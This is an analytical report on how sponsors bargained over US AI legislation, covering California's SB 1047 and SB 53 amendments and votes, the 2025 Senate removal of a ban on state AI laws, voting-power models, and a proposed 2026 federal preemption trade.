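On August 21, Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between the original and the one Anthropic had proposed. The company now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. In July, it had said it would not support the bill as it stood. It had offered support if Wiener made its full list of changes, but he made only some of them, and the company stopped short of an endorsement.

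Other developers did not move even that far. OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener a letter opposing the amended bill on the same day. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the company argued that AI rules should come from the federal government, and Wiener replied that it had not criticised a single provision. If he was right, he could not have satisfied OpenAI by changing the text. Shortly before the amendments, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google had also sent lawmakers long letters about the bill. None of the three publicly supported it after it was amended.

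The amendments also did not win over some members of Congress from Wiener's own party. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements in a letter to the Assembly's Speaker but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

### More votes against a weaker bill

The final tallies come from FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

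| Date in 2024 | Vote on SB 1047 | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 21 | Senate | 32 | 1 |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| July 2 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| August 15 | Assembly Appropriations Committee, with the amendments | 11 | 3 |
| August 28 | Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| August 29 | Senate, agreeing to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

The Senate is the only chamber where the same members voted before and after the August amendments. Support fell by two votes and opposition rose by eight, although the amendments had made the bill less burdensome for companies. Most of the new opponents may have been senators who had not voted in May, since the number not voting fell from seven in May to one in August.

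The amendments did not necessarily lose Wiener any votes. The campaign against the bill had grown over the summer, and he might have lost more senators without the changes. But he needed only 21 votes, so the concessions decided the Senate vote only if at least ten of the 30 senators who voted yes would have rejected the earlier version.

The Assembly vote was closer. Wiener had seven votes more than the 41 he needed, so the amendments decided the result if they kept at least eight members on his side. That is quite possible, since OpenAI and several members of Congress publicly opposed the bill.

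Early counts also suggest that the Assembly vote may have been closer than 48 to 16. Ghaffary (2024) reported that evening that the bill had passed by 41 to 9, and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener) gave 49 to 15. Assembly members can add or change their votes after a roll call if the outcome stays the same, which probably explains the differences. If the first count was taken when the bill reached 41, the last seven supporters joined after it had passed. They might have been loyal supporters who were out of the room, or members who would not have wanted to cast the deciding vote. In the second case, Wiener had no votes to spare, and any concession that kept a single member's support was worth making.

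### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model. Finally, he objected to a lack of evidence and wanted rules based on an analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

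Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and he thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. OpenAI's main complaint, that regulation should be left to the federal government, was therefore not among his stated reasons for the veto.

Most of Wiener's concessions did not address Newsom's stated objection either. The August amendments dealt with the regulator, the penalties and the standard of care, while Newsom objected to the bill's scope. One amendment even narrowed that scope by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing large model.

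Newsom's signing of SB 53 is a good reason to doubt that account, however, because SB 53 also sets its coverage by computing power and company size and is at least as open to the criticism that it ignores small, dangerous models. His view of size thresholds may have changed by then. He may also have cared more in 2024 about the burden on California's AI companies, which he praised at the start of the veto message, or about the 165 companies and organisations that San Francisco Public Press counted as registered opponents. If so, the August amendments addressed the right subjects but did not go far enough.

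### The July version of SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of AI and policy experts to recommend an approach. In their June 2025 report, they favoured transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. By then the Senate had passed SB 53 as a much smaller bill that protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. On July 8, three weeks after the report, Wiener amended the bill to require safety plans, public reports on new models and the reporting of serious incidents.

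The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, chaired by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then strengthened the bill. According to its July analysis (2025), its amendments added yearly independent audits from 2030, to match the experts' recommendation on outside assessment. They also gave companies 24 hours to report an incident that posed an imminent threat, and exempted developers with less than $100 million in revenue.

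Most of the provisions Wiener later gave up were only weeks old. The votes in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) look different when read alongside the bill's contents.

| Date in 2025 | Vote on SB 53 | For | Against | Main contents at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 28 | Senate | 37 | 0 | Whistleblowers and public computing |
| July 16 | Assembly privacy committee | 10 | 0 | Safety plans, incident reports and, by this vote, audits |
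| September 12 | Assembly | 59 | 7 | Safety plans and incident reports, without audits |
| September 13 | Senate | 29 | 8 | The same |

The bill the Senate voted on in September was far more demanding than the one it had passed in May, even after Wiener had weakened it, so the fall from 37 votes to 29 does not show that the September concessions backfired. Because no full chamber voted on the version with audits, nobody knows how many members it would have lost.

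### What Wiener gave up in 2025

The Appropriations Committee released SB 53 on August 29, and Wiener's amendments appeared in print on September 2 and September 5. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in its September analysis and said their purpose was "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
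| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Only employees responsible for the most serious risks |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves | Always reportable | Reportable only if someone dies or is injured |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
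| Power to change which developers the law covers | Attorney General | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

The committee's list also includes new exemptions for false statements made in good faith and for losses in share value, and a ban on cities and counties making their own rules for frontier models.

Under the audit requirement, auditors would have checked only whether companies followed their own plans, and would not have started until 2030. The loss of contractor protections also affected outside scrutiny, because companies often hire outside specialists to attack their models and look for dangerous behaviour. The committee pointed out that these testers would no longer have whistleblower protection under the bill.

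The change to incident reports is harder to defend. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, explained to San Francisco Public Press that someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to remove its safeguards. Such a theft is an early warning of harm, but under the final text a company may not have to report it until somebody has been hurt.

But at least one September change broadened the bill. The July version defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, and the final version lowered the threshold to 50. Bauer-Kahan had questioned the higher figure at a hearing.

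Anthropic endorsed SB 53 after these changes. The bill now included three things the company had asked Wiener for in 2024: a 15-day reporting deadline, freedom for companies to decide what their safety plans contained, and whistleblower rules that left out contractors. But Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that transparency alone was not enough, because companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. It had called stronger incentives "essential" and suggested liability as one of several ways to provide them. SB 53 does not penalise a company for having a poor plan. Anthropic accepted less than it had once said a good law needed, which suggests that Wiener had some room to keep a stronger bill without losing Anthropic's support.

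### Did the concessions win lawmakers' votes?

SB 53 passed with 18 more votes than it needed in the Assembly and eight more in the Senate, so the September changes decided the outcome only if at least 19 Assembly members or nine senators would otherwise have withheld their votes.

The one recorded vote to add audits makes this look unlikely. Ten of the 15 members of the privacy committee voted for the bill on July 16, none voted against it, and five did not vote. The same proportions in the whole Assembly would have given the bill 53 votes. This estimate is crude, since committee members are not a random sample and legislators sometimes let a bill out of committee that they would not support on the floor, but it leaves a margin of 12 votes over the 41 needed to pass.

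Some of the 18 spare votes were useful as insurance, especially against opponents as rich as the largest technology companies. The session was also about to end, and a failed vote could have delayed Wiener's bill until 2026. But a sponsor seeking insurance would normally make concessions to particular doubtful members. The published list mentions only the opposition's concerns, and the organisations that opposed SB 53 had no votes.

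This explanation is more convincing if it is limited to the few lawmakers who could stop the bill in committee. In both years, the first round of late changes came as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private, twice a year, which bills go to the full Assembly. In August 2025 it was considering SB 53 along with 260 others, according to San Francisco Public Press. If the chair or the Assembly's leaders wanted a weaker bill, Wiener had to satisfy them first, however many members would have voted for the stronger one, so the 59 votes are not evidence for or against such a negotiation.

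SB 53 left the committee on August 29, a week before the rules on stolen weights and the $500 million threshold changed on September 5. Wiener therefore did not need those changes to get the bill released, unless he had promised them in advance.

### Did they win Newsom's signature?

Governor Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, a similar bill. SB 53 passed both chambers with majorities above two-thirds, but he had no reason to fear an override. A sponsor in that position would sensibly care more about the governor's support than about a 60th vote in the Assembly.

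Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and commissioned a report. Wiener waited for the report before adding the main provisions of SB 53, and Newsom signed the bill. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, confirmed to San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office took part in the discussions that led to the late amendments, along with technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

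Some of the changes also look like ones a governor might request. Under the July version, companies would report incidents to the Attorney General, who could also change which developers the law covered. California elects its attorney general separately, so the governor does not control the office. By September, the bill sent the reports to the Office of Emergency Services and had the Department of Technology advise on coverage. Both agencies answer to the governor. But companies might also have wanted the reports moved, because they would rather report an accident to an emergency agency than to a prosecutor, so the changes are only suggestive evidence of a governor's request.

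Two other changes, dropping the audits and raising the revenue threshold, are hard to explain this way because they moved SB 53 further from the report by Newsom's own experts. The experts had recommended independent evaluation and warned against thresholds based on company size. Newsom may have wanted the changes anyway, but the report gave Wiener a good argument for refusing them.

Wiener probably made the concession that mattered most to Newsom before the September amendments. SB 1047 would have banned dangerous releases, required a shutdown capability, and set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, or 30% for repeat offences. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have been $100 million. SB 53 never contained the ban or the shutdown requirement, and its July version had a maximum penalty of $10 million. It is quite possible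 that these earlier concessions persuaded Newsom to sign and that the September amendments, which were small by comparison, added little.

### Concessions to groups that stayed opposed

In July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and allied technology trade groups opposed it unless Wiener amended it. In September, after a dozen changes meant to address their concerns, the committee recorded the same positions. It cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update them, since the last amendments were less than a week old.

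The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote a joint letter about the September 5 text, thanking Wiener for "meaningful improvements" and asking for more. Wiener had cut the maximum penalty by 90%, to $1 million, but they called that excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, more flexibility on the 15-day deadline and no special whistleblower rules for AI.

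The three groups also objected to one of the concessions, the exemption for smaller developers, because a small company could build a dangerous model too. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example, and they had taken the same position on SB 1047. By their argument, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million made the bill worse. That change must have been meant to satisfy someone else, perhaps the younger AI companies and their investors, or a governor who did not want to burden them.

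The amendments also failed to win over most large developers. San Francisco Public Press reported that only Anthropic publicly supported SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with state law. The final bill partly allows this by letting the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal standard in place of California's if it is at least as strict. Google took no public position, and Meta set up a super PAC to resist regulation.

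So the explanation that Wiener made concessions to parties he did not need has some support, but it fits some concessions better than others. Lower penalties and narrower definitions went to trade groups that remained opposed. They may have fought less hard as a result, and a governor can more easily ignore a mild letter of opposition than a furious one like those Newsom had seen the year before. A campaign can benefit from its concessions even when an opponent's official position stays the same, but it cannot show afterwards that it did.

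Anthropic had no votes either, but its endorsement let Newsom point to a California company that built frontier models and said it could comply. It is doubtful that Wiener had to drop the audits to get that endorsement. In its August 2024 letter to Newsom, Anthropic raised concerns about how SB 1047's audits would work in practice, but it also named outside auditors as one way to keep regulation adaptable. The company later backed the Illinois bill that requires outside audits.

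The people who know which explanation is right have not said. Mebust said Anthropic gave technical assistance and Wiener talked with TechNet, but when San Francisco Public Press asked who had been involved in individual edits, a spokesperson replied, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." Wiener said he could not recall many details after the end-of-session rush. The dates can rule out some explanations for particular changes, but without drafts, emails or a private vote count, they cannot show who insisted on removing the audits.

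### A weaker law or a bad bargain

One argument for the result is that SB 53 became law, unlike SB 1047. Before SB 53, a company could drop its safety plan or mislead the public about it without breaking any law specific to frontier AI. Woodside called the new disclosure duties an "evidence-generating policy" that could help lawmakers decide what to regulate next. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, thought the bill had left a dangerous gap on stolen model weights. But she argued that even a low fine matters, because companies have no reason to comply if breaking the rules costs nothing.

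Critics argue that Wiener gave up valuable protections and got little for them. San Francisco Public Press calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that killed 50 people would come to $20,000 per life, and put the combined value of the five companies covered at nearly $5.7 trillion. The per-life figure is a little unfair, since the fine punishes violations of SB 53's own rules and does not replace a company's ordinary liability for deaths it causes. The companies' size is a stronger point, because they could treat a $1 million penalty as a minor expense, so the law relies heavily on embarrassment.

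The two sides disagree about whether Newsom would have signed the July version. Suppose a safety group valued that version at 100 and the final law at 60, and was sure Newsom would sign the final law. By the rule for comparing offers, the September concessions were worth making only if the July version had less than a 60% chance of becoming law. Someone who remembers the veto of SB 1047 might put that chance at 30%, while someone who notices that the July bill followed the recommendations of Newsom's own experts and had already dropped most of what companies opposed in SB 1047 might put it at 80%.

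The value of 60 is also debatable. A group that expected dangerous models well before 2030 would lose little from the removal of an audit requirement that was due to start that year. The same group might lose more from the narrower reporting of stolen weights than from any other change on the list, because that change took effect in the years that worried the group most.

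## Holdouts and the 2025 fight over a ban on state AI laws

The US Senate passed President Trump's tax and spending bill 51 to 50 on July 1, 2025, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump's 'One Big, Beautiful Bill' passed in the Senate* (2025) reports that three Republicans voted against it: Susan Collins, Rand Paul and Thom Tillis. A fourth could have defeated it, and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was the most likely to do so. NOTUS's *Inside Lisa Murkowski's 'Agonizing' Reconciliation Vote* reports that she backed the bill after winning exemptions from food-assistance rules, a tax break for Alaskan whaling captains and a $50 billion fund for rural hospitals.

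Murkowski was a holdout, meaning a member who is pivotal, or believed to be, and withholds support to obtain a concession. All 50 Republicans who voted for the bill were technically pivotal, since it would have failed if any one of them had voted no. But most of them wanted it to pass and could not credibly threaten to vote against it.

A few hours earlier, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from the same bill. The ban's sponsor, Ted Cruz, had made a deal with one holdout, but the holdout backed out of the deal within a day.

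### What the last vote is worth

The concessions a holdout can win depend on what the sponsors would lose without that vote. Suppose a bill is worth 100 to its sponsors and has 50 of the 51 votes it needs. If it fails, they can try again next year, which is worth 30 to them now. They would therefore accept changes that lower the bill's value to them by up to 70 to get the last vote, even if the member would have settled for a change that lowered it by 5. The 40th supporter could not have asked for nearly as much, because the sponsors would still have needed 11 more votes and might have had to make concessions for those too.

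A holdout can demand less when another undecided member could also cast the 51st vote. If that other member would accept a change that reduces the sponsors' payoff by 12, the holdout cannot insist on one that reduces it by more. NOTUS writes that Republican leaders apparently saw Murkowski as the "most gettable" senator, which suggests that they had compared her with the others.

The sponsors are safer still if they win both votes, because neither member can then defeat the bill alone.

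### Measuring how often a member is pivotal

*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) proposed an index that measures this kind of power without knowing how members will vote. The index assumes that members join a coalition one at a time and that every order is equally likely. A member's score is the share of orders in which that member turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

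Four parties can join in 24 different orders. With 40, 26, 25 and 9 seats and a threshold of 51, any two of the three larger parties can win, so the second of those three to join is always pivotal. Each of them is second in eight of the 24 orders, so each scores one third. The nine-seat party never completes a majority, so it scores zero.

The scores change if two seats move from the 26-seat party to the largest one:

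| Party | Score with 40, 26, 25 and 9 seats | Score with 42, 24, 25 and 9 seats |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Loses two seats | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 25 seats | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 9 seats | 0 | 1/6 |

The largest party is now pivotal whenever it joins second or third, which happens half the time. The other three parties are each pivotal one-sixth of the time, even though one has nearly three times as many seats as another.

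Luxembourg was once in the same position as the nine-seat party. A decision in the council of the early European Economic Community needed 12 votes. Luxembourg had one vote and every other country had an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result (Numbers and Shapes, *Voting power*).

The index helps compare voting rules but is of little use for analyzing a particular bill. For a simple majority vote, it gives each of the 100 senators a score of one hundredth, including those whose votes are already certain. A campaign has to set those senators aside and work out who is pivotal among the rest.

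### Why three votes can cost less than two

A spare member also weakens holdouts in a less obvious way. Groseclose and Snyder's argument for rewarding extra members assumes an opponent who bids last. *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) reaches a similar result without a rival.

In their example, a committee of three needs two votes to pass a proposal that every member dislikes. Each member's dislike is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only that member knows it. A sponsor who wants to be certain the proposal passes publicly promises a reward to anyone who votes yes.

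If the sponsor rewards only two members, both must vote yes, so each knows that refusing would defeat the proposal. A member whose dislike of the proposal is close to 1 will agree only for a reward of about 1. The sponsor does not know which members feel that strongly, so it has to offer 1 to each of the two, for a total of 2.

If the sponsor rewards all three members, a member's vote may not decide the result. Suppose each member votes yes when their dislike is below some limit v. Any one vote then decides the result only if exactly one of the other two members votes yes, which happens with probability 2v(1 − v). For a member whose dislike is exactly v, the expected loss from voting yes is v × 2v(1 − v).

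| Limit on dislike (v) | Chance that one vote decides | Expected cost of voting yes at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 32% | 0.064 |
| 0.4 | 48% | 0.192 |
| 0.6 | 48% | 0.288 |
| 0.667 | 44% | 0.296 |
| 0.8 | 32% | 0.256 |
| 1 | 0% | 0 |

The cost never exceeds 8/27, or about 0.296. If the reward is smaller than that, members could settle into a pattern in which those who dislike the proposal most refuse, and the proposal might fail. Any reward above 8/27 rules out that pattern, and all three vote yes. Three such rewards, each slightly more than 8/27, cost just over 8/9 in total, less than half the price of two votes.

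Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that, when members vote at the same time, the cheapest plan always rewards at least about 50% more members than the threshold, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. In a 100-seat chamber with a threshold of 51, that means rewarding at least 76 members. The result assumes that every member dislikes the proposal, so it does not apply to a bill that many members already support.

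The saving also depends on public offers. An earlier version, *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), shows that it disappears if each member sees only their own offer. Members would again ask for 1, because they would suspect the sponsor of having secretly rewarded just two of them, which would make each vote decisive. A campaign that wants holdouts to lower their demands therefore has to show them that it has other votes.

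The model assumes that members care whether the proposal passes but not how their own vote looks, which matters a great deal to politicians. A senator may refuse to vote for a bill that is certain to pass if a yes vote would make their supporters furious.

### A ten-year ban in the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024. Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025, and House Republicans put it in their budget bill. Their version barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or automated decision systems. The House passed the bill 215 to 214, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

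Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, then said she had not known about the ban when she voted for the bill. Nguyen reports in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* that Greene threatened to vote against the bill if the Senate sent it back with the ban still in it.

Cruz made the ban a condition for receiving federal money so that it would fit the Senate's rules for budget reconciliation. His first version applied to a $42 billion broadband programme. After the Senate parliamentarian asked for a rewrite, he tied the ban to a new $500 million fund, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, argued that a loophole still put the whole $42 billion at risk. Her claim gave opponents a second argument, about rural internet access, that could appeal to senators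 with no interest in AI.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47. An amendment fails on a tie, so opponents needed 51 votes to remove the ban, which meant every Democrat and four Republicans. On June 27, the Texas Tribune (2025) named Republicans Josh Hawley, Ron Johnson, Rand Paul and Marsha Blackburn as the ban's most ardent opponents.

### The deal and its collapse

Blackburn's two main concerns were Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI copies of their voices, and the Kids Online Safety Act, which she had spent years trying to pass in Congress. Cruz could help with both because he was writing the ban and chaired the committee that could advance her bill.

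On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Blackburn dropped her planned amendment to remove the ban, according to Axios' *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal* (2025). She also said she looked forward to working with Cruz to pass the Kids Online Safety Act. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a Politico report that she agreed to the deal partly in the hope of doing so.

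That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the exemptions covered a state law only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI systems. Arnold and Bullock concluded that the deal would probably not protect the laws Blackburn cared about.

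Supporters of the ban read the text differently. The R Street Institute predicted in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that states would stretch the exemption to cover many AI rules. But Arnold and Bullock's argument did not depend on a court agreeing with them, because an unclear clause would let companies challenge Tennessee's laws and force the state to defend them for years.

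On Monday, a coalition of more than 130 organisations objected to the new wording. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* includes a statement from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, complaining that the senators had written it without the group's input. A dockworkers' union opposed the deal because it would still prevent states from protecting workers from automation.

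Conservative activists were also attacking the deal. Mike Davis, a lawyer with ties to the White House, used Steve Bannon's podcast to urge listeners to phone their senators about what he called "AI amnesty". Davis told Nguyen that 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon said he had called Blackburn that morning and offered his audience's support if she backed out.

Blackburn announced at about 8 p.m. that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". An hour later she filed an amendment with Cantwell to remove the whole ban, and Collins joined them. Some of the ban's supporters hoped that Trump would endorse it during the night and win back Republican votes, but he made no statement. The Senate voted shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, and only Tillis voted to keep the ban.

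### Was Blackburn the only senator Cruz needed?

A concession to one holdout can fail because the sponsor also needed someone else's vote. Whether Cruz made this mistake depends largely on how firmly Johnson opposed the ban. The Texas Tribune listed him as a firm opponent, but Nguyen's account omits him and puts the Senate at 50 to 50 after Blackburn's withdrawal.

| Stage | Votes to remove the ban, without Johnson | With Johnson |
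|---|---|---|
| Before the deal | 50 | 51 |
| After the deal | 49 | 50 |
| After Blackburn withdrew | 50 | 51 |
| After Collins joined | 51 | 52 |

These totals assume that all 47 Democrats, Hawley and Paul would have voted to remove the ban at any point in the fight. If Johnson would also have done so, opponents needed only one more Republican to replace Blackburn, and Collins was an obvious candidate.

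Any two of Blackburn, Johnson and Collins could have given opponents a majority. The three larger parties in the earlier example were in the same position, so each senator scores one third on Shapley and Shubik's index. Cruz also needed two of the three, since he had at most 48 votes from other Republicans and needed 50 to keep the ban. His deal with Blackburn brought him to 49 at most.

However, Cruz may already have had another vote. Nguyen reports that the ban seemed to have enough support on Monday morning. Cruz said afterwards that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Collins declared her support for the amendment only after Blackburn had changed sides, and might not have supported it if Blackburn had not. The evidence therefore does not show that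 Cruz chose the wrong senator, or too few.

It shows that Cruz had no protection if she changed her mind. If he had reached agreements with two of the three senators, and each had an independent 80% chance of keeping to it, the ban would have survived 64% of the time. Agreements with all three would have raised that to about 90%. But each further exemption would have made the ban less useful to companies that wanted a single national rule. The R Street Institute also warned that specific exemptions invite demands for "an ever-expanding list".

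Cruz faced holdouts in the House too. The bill had first passed there by one vote, and on July 3 the House passed the final version by 218 to 214, according to Inside Privacy. If the ban had still been in the bill, Greene and one other Republican who had voted yes could have defeated it by switching to no. Cruz and his allies had put the ban in a bill that was sure to get a vote, but the narrow margins let a few members threaten the whole bill over one section. Cruz's deal with Blackburn gave Greene no reason to withdraw her threat, because Greene objected to any federal limit on the states.

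### Why Blackburn could not keep the deal

Blackburn was bargaining partly on behalf of musicians, parents and conservatives who distrusted technology companies. Once those allies rejected the terms, she stood to lose more by keeping the deal than she would gain from it. This explains the collapse better than a miscount does, since she reversed herself in less than 24 hours while Cruz's offer stayed the same.

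People disagree about what changed Blackburn's mind. Bannon and Davis took much of the credit, and the Future of Life Institute's Jason Van Beek supported their account. Transformer also credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Institute for Law & AI, because advocacy groups sent Arnold and Bullock's analysis to Senate leaders. Blackburn blamed "problems with the language", and her spokesperson denied that Bannon had persuaded her.

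If the wording was the problem, Cruz might have saved the deal by removing "undue or disproportionate burden" from the exemptions. If Blackburn's allies would have rejected any ban, better wording would only have delayed her withdrawal. The public evidence slightly favours wording as the explanation, since Blackburn had accepted a ban when she thought the exemptions worked. But her final statement went well beyond wording and asked Congress to pass laws on children's safety and privacy before it blocked any state laws.

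The first explanation is less reassuring for AI safety groups. The exemptions covered children and artists but not rules for frontier developers. Transformer concluded that the vote was a victory for groups hostile to technology companies more than for AI safety, and guessed that a ban covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed. A working version of Blackburn's exemptions might have kept her vote while leaving states unable to enforce frontier AI laws for five years.

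Cruz could have shown the text to Blackburn's allies before announcing the deal. They might have leaked it or demanded more, but he would have found the problem while he could still fix it. An AI safety campaign has the same reason to check a concession with the groups a holdout listens to, especially if the holdout is asking for something on their behalf.

Breaking the agreement may have hurt Blackburn. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that her reversal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" behind the Kids Online Safety Act (*What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy*, 2025). The bill already faced resistance from House Republicans, so the broken deal cannot explain all of its difficulties. But the chairman with whom she had made the deal could schedule the bill for a committee vote, and other senators had reason to question whether she would keep her next promise.

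### How 51 votes became 99

Opponents of the ban needed four Republican votes and got 52. Forty-eight senators could have switched sides without changing the result. The final tally therefore doesn't show how close the ban was to surviving on Monday.

Cruz is the clearest example. He had written the Senate version, negotiated to save it and defended it that night, then voted to remove it. He acknowledged that "many of my colleagues would prefer not to vote on this matter" (*Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*). Once the ban was going to lose, a senator who voted for it would have angered governors and activists and gained nothing. Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the ban, had just announced his retirement and had less reason to worry about angering them.

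Some of the 52 Republicans probably disliked the ban. Seventeen Republican governors had asked Congress to remove it, and John Cornyn of Texas had expressed concern about its effect on his state's new AI law. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network as saying that in the early hours everyone realised "the votes weren't there". His account doesn't show whether the ban had lost by one vote or by twenty.

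Other Republicans may have wanted to protect the budget bill. Their leaders had no votes to spare in the Senate, a House member was threatening to oppose the bill over the ban, and the White House wanted the bill finished by July 4. A senator who liked the ban could reasonably have decided that keeping it was not worth risking the bill's tax cuts.

The Senate also never voted on the compromise, a five-year ban with exemptions. Cruz withdrew it, so the 99-to-1 vote was on an amendment to remove the original ten-year ban, which had no exemptions. A senator who would have accepted the compromise could still have voted to remove the original, so the vote is a poor guide to how many senators would support a narrower ban.

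Within days of the vote, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he would keep working to override state AI laws, and new proposals followed. For a campaign against those proposals, the four or five Republicans who opposed the ban before it had clearly lost were a better starting estimate of Republican support than the 52 who voted against it at 4 a.m.

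## The 2026 dispute over trading state laws for federal safety rules

Ted Cruz's ban on state AI laws would not have replaced them with federal safety rules. After the Senate removed the ban from the budget bill in July 2025, supporters of preemption needed to offer more in return. Later that year, as Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that an ordinary bill would need about seven Democratic senators. Its sponsors would probably have to include some substantive federal AI policy to win them.

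The result was a proposed trade in which Congress would set safety rules for frontier developers and federal law would displace some state AI laws. Safety groups disagreed about whether to accept it, and the terms changed several times in 2026.

### Ball's offer

Dean Ball, a policy writer who had worked on AI in the Trump administration, drafted a bill for such a trade in autumn 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* explains that the bill would require developers that spend heavily on AI research to publish how they test for and reduce the most serious risks. Companies with widely used language models would also have to publish a "model specification" describing how they intend a model to behave, and say what they change for children.

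In return, for three years states could not pass new laws aimed at AI developers on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still apply general laws on matters such as consumer protection and privacy. The federal duties would be permanent.

The deal offered safety groups a permanent federal safety requirement in exchange for three years of preemption of state laws. But Ball based the requirement on California's SB 53, which was already law, so safety groups would have gained a national version of something they mostly had. Ball told companies that the requirement was about as small a concession as they could hope to make for preemption.

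### The argument for an early deal

Leicht supported the trade but wanted stronger safety rules. He doubted that safety groups would risk their alliances for a federal copy of SB 53, and suggested adding at least light testing before release or basic regulation of the companies themselves. His reasons were mostly about coalitions, which Ball's proposal does not discuss.

Leicht began by arguing that voters who encounter AI in daily life worry about their jobs and their children, and that very few worry about frontier models. As AI became a bigger political issue, lawmakers would therefore write bills about employment and child safety, most of which would do nothing about catastrophic risks.

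He then argued that an alliance can agree on what to block without agreeing on what to pass. Unions and child-safety groups readily opposed a ten-year ban because it threatened the state laws each group favoured. But a union has little reason to use its influence for a frontier safety bill when it could support one about layoffs.

Safety groups would therefore lose influence within the alliance as their partners gained it, so Leicht expected the partners to let frontier rules be cut from a larger bill.

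The industry's position would get worse too. Preemption was already unpopular, and attack ads about harm to children would make it harder to vote for. Leicht concluded that companies would concede the most in exchange for preemption while they still had a chance of winning it, and that safety groups should make a deal before both sides lost control of the debate.

He also thought it was a mistake to wait for the midterms. The new Congress would not meet until January 2027, a long delay when AI is advancing quickly, and a bill with only Democratic support would be unlikely to get through the Senate anyway. Leicht argued in *The Night Before Preemption* that delay could stop the industry from getting preemption but gave safety groups no way to pass laws of their own.

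The deal also needed a president who would sign it. Leicht argued in *The Devil You Know* that the "tech right", the technology investors and officials close to President Trump, would be a better partner than the populists likely to replace them. The tech right has few voters but had a lot of influence in the White House, and such a partner can be worth more than one with several votes in Congress. Leicht expected that influence to shrink as AI became a bigger issue, which was another reason to make the deal soon.

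The hardest part of Leicht's proposal is that safety groups would be trading away state laws that matter more to their allies than to them, on subjects such as discrimination and mental health. He wanted narrow safety rules and somewhat broader preemption, because companies would not give up much for less. Leicht recognised this problem and advised safety groups to negotiate quietly, since their allies would punish them if the talks became public and then failed.

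### The argument for holding out

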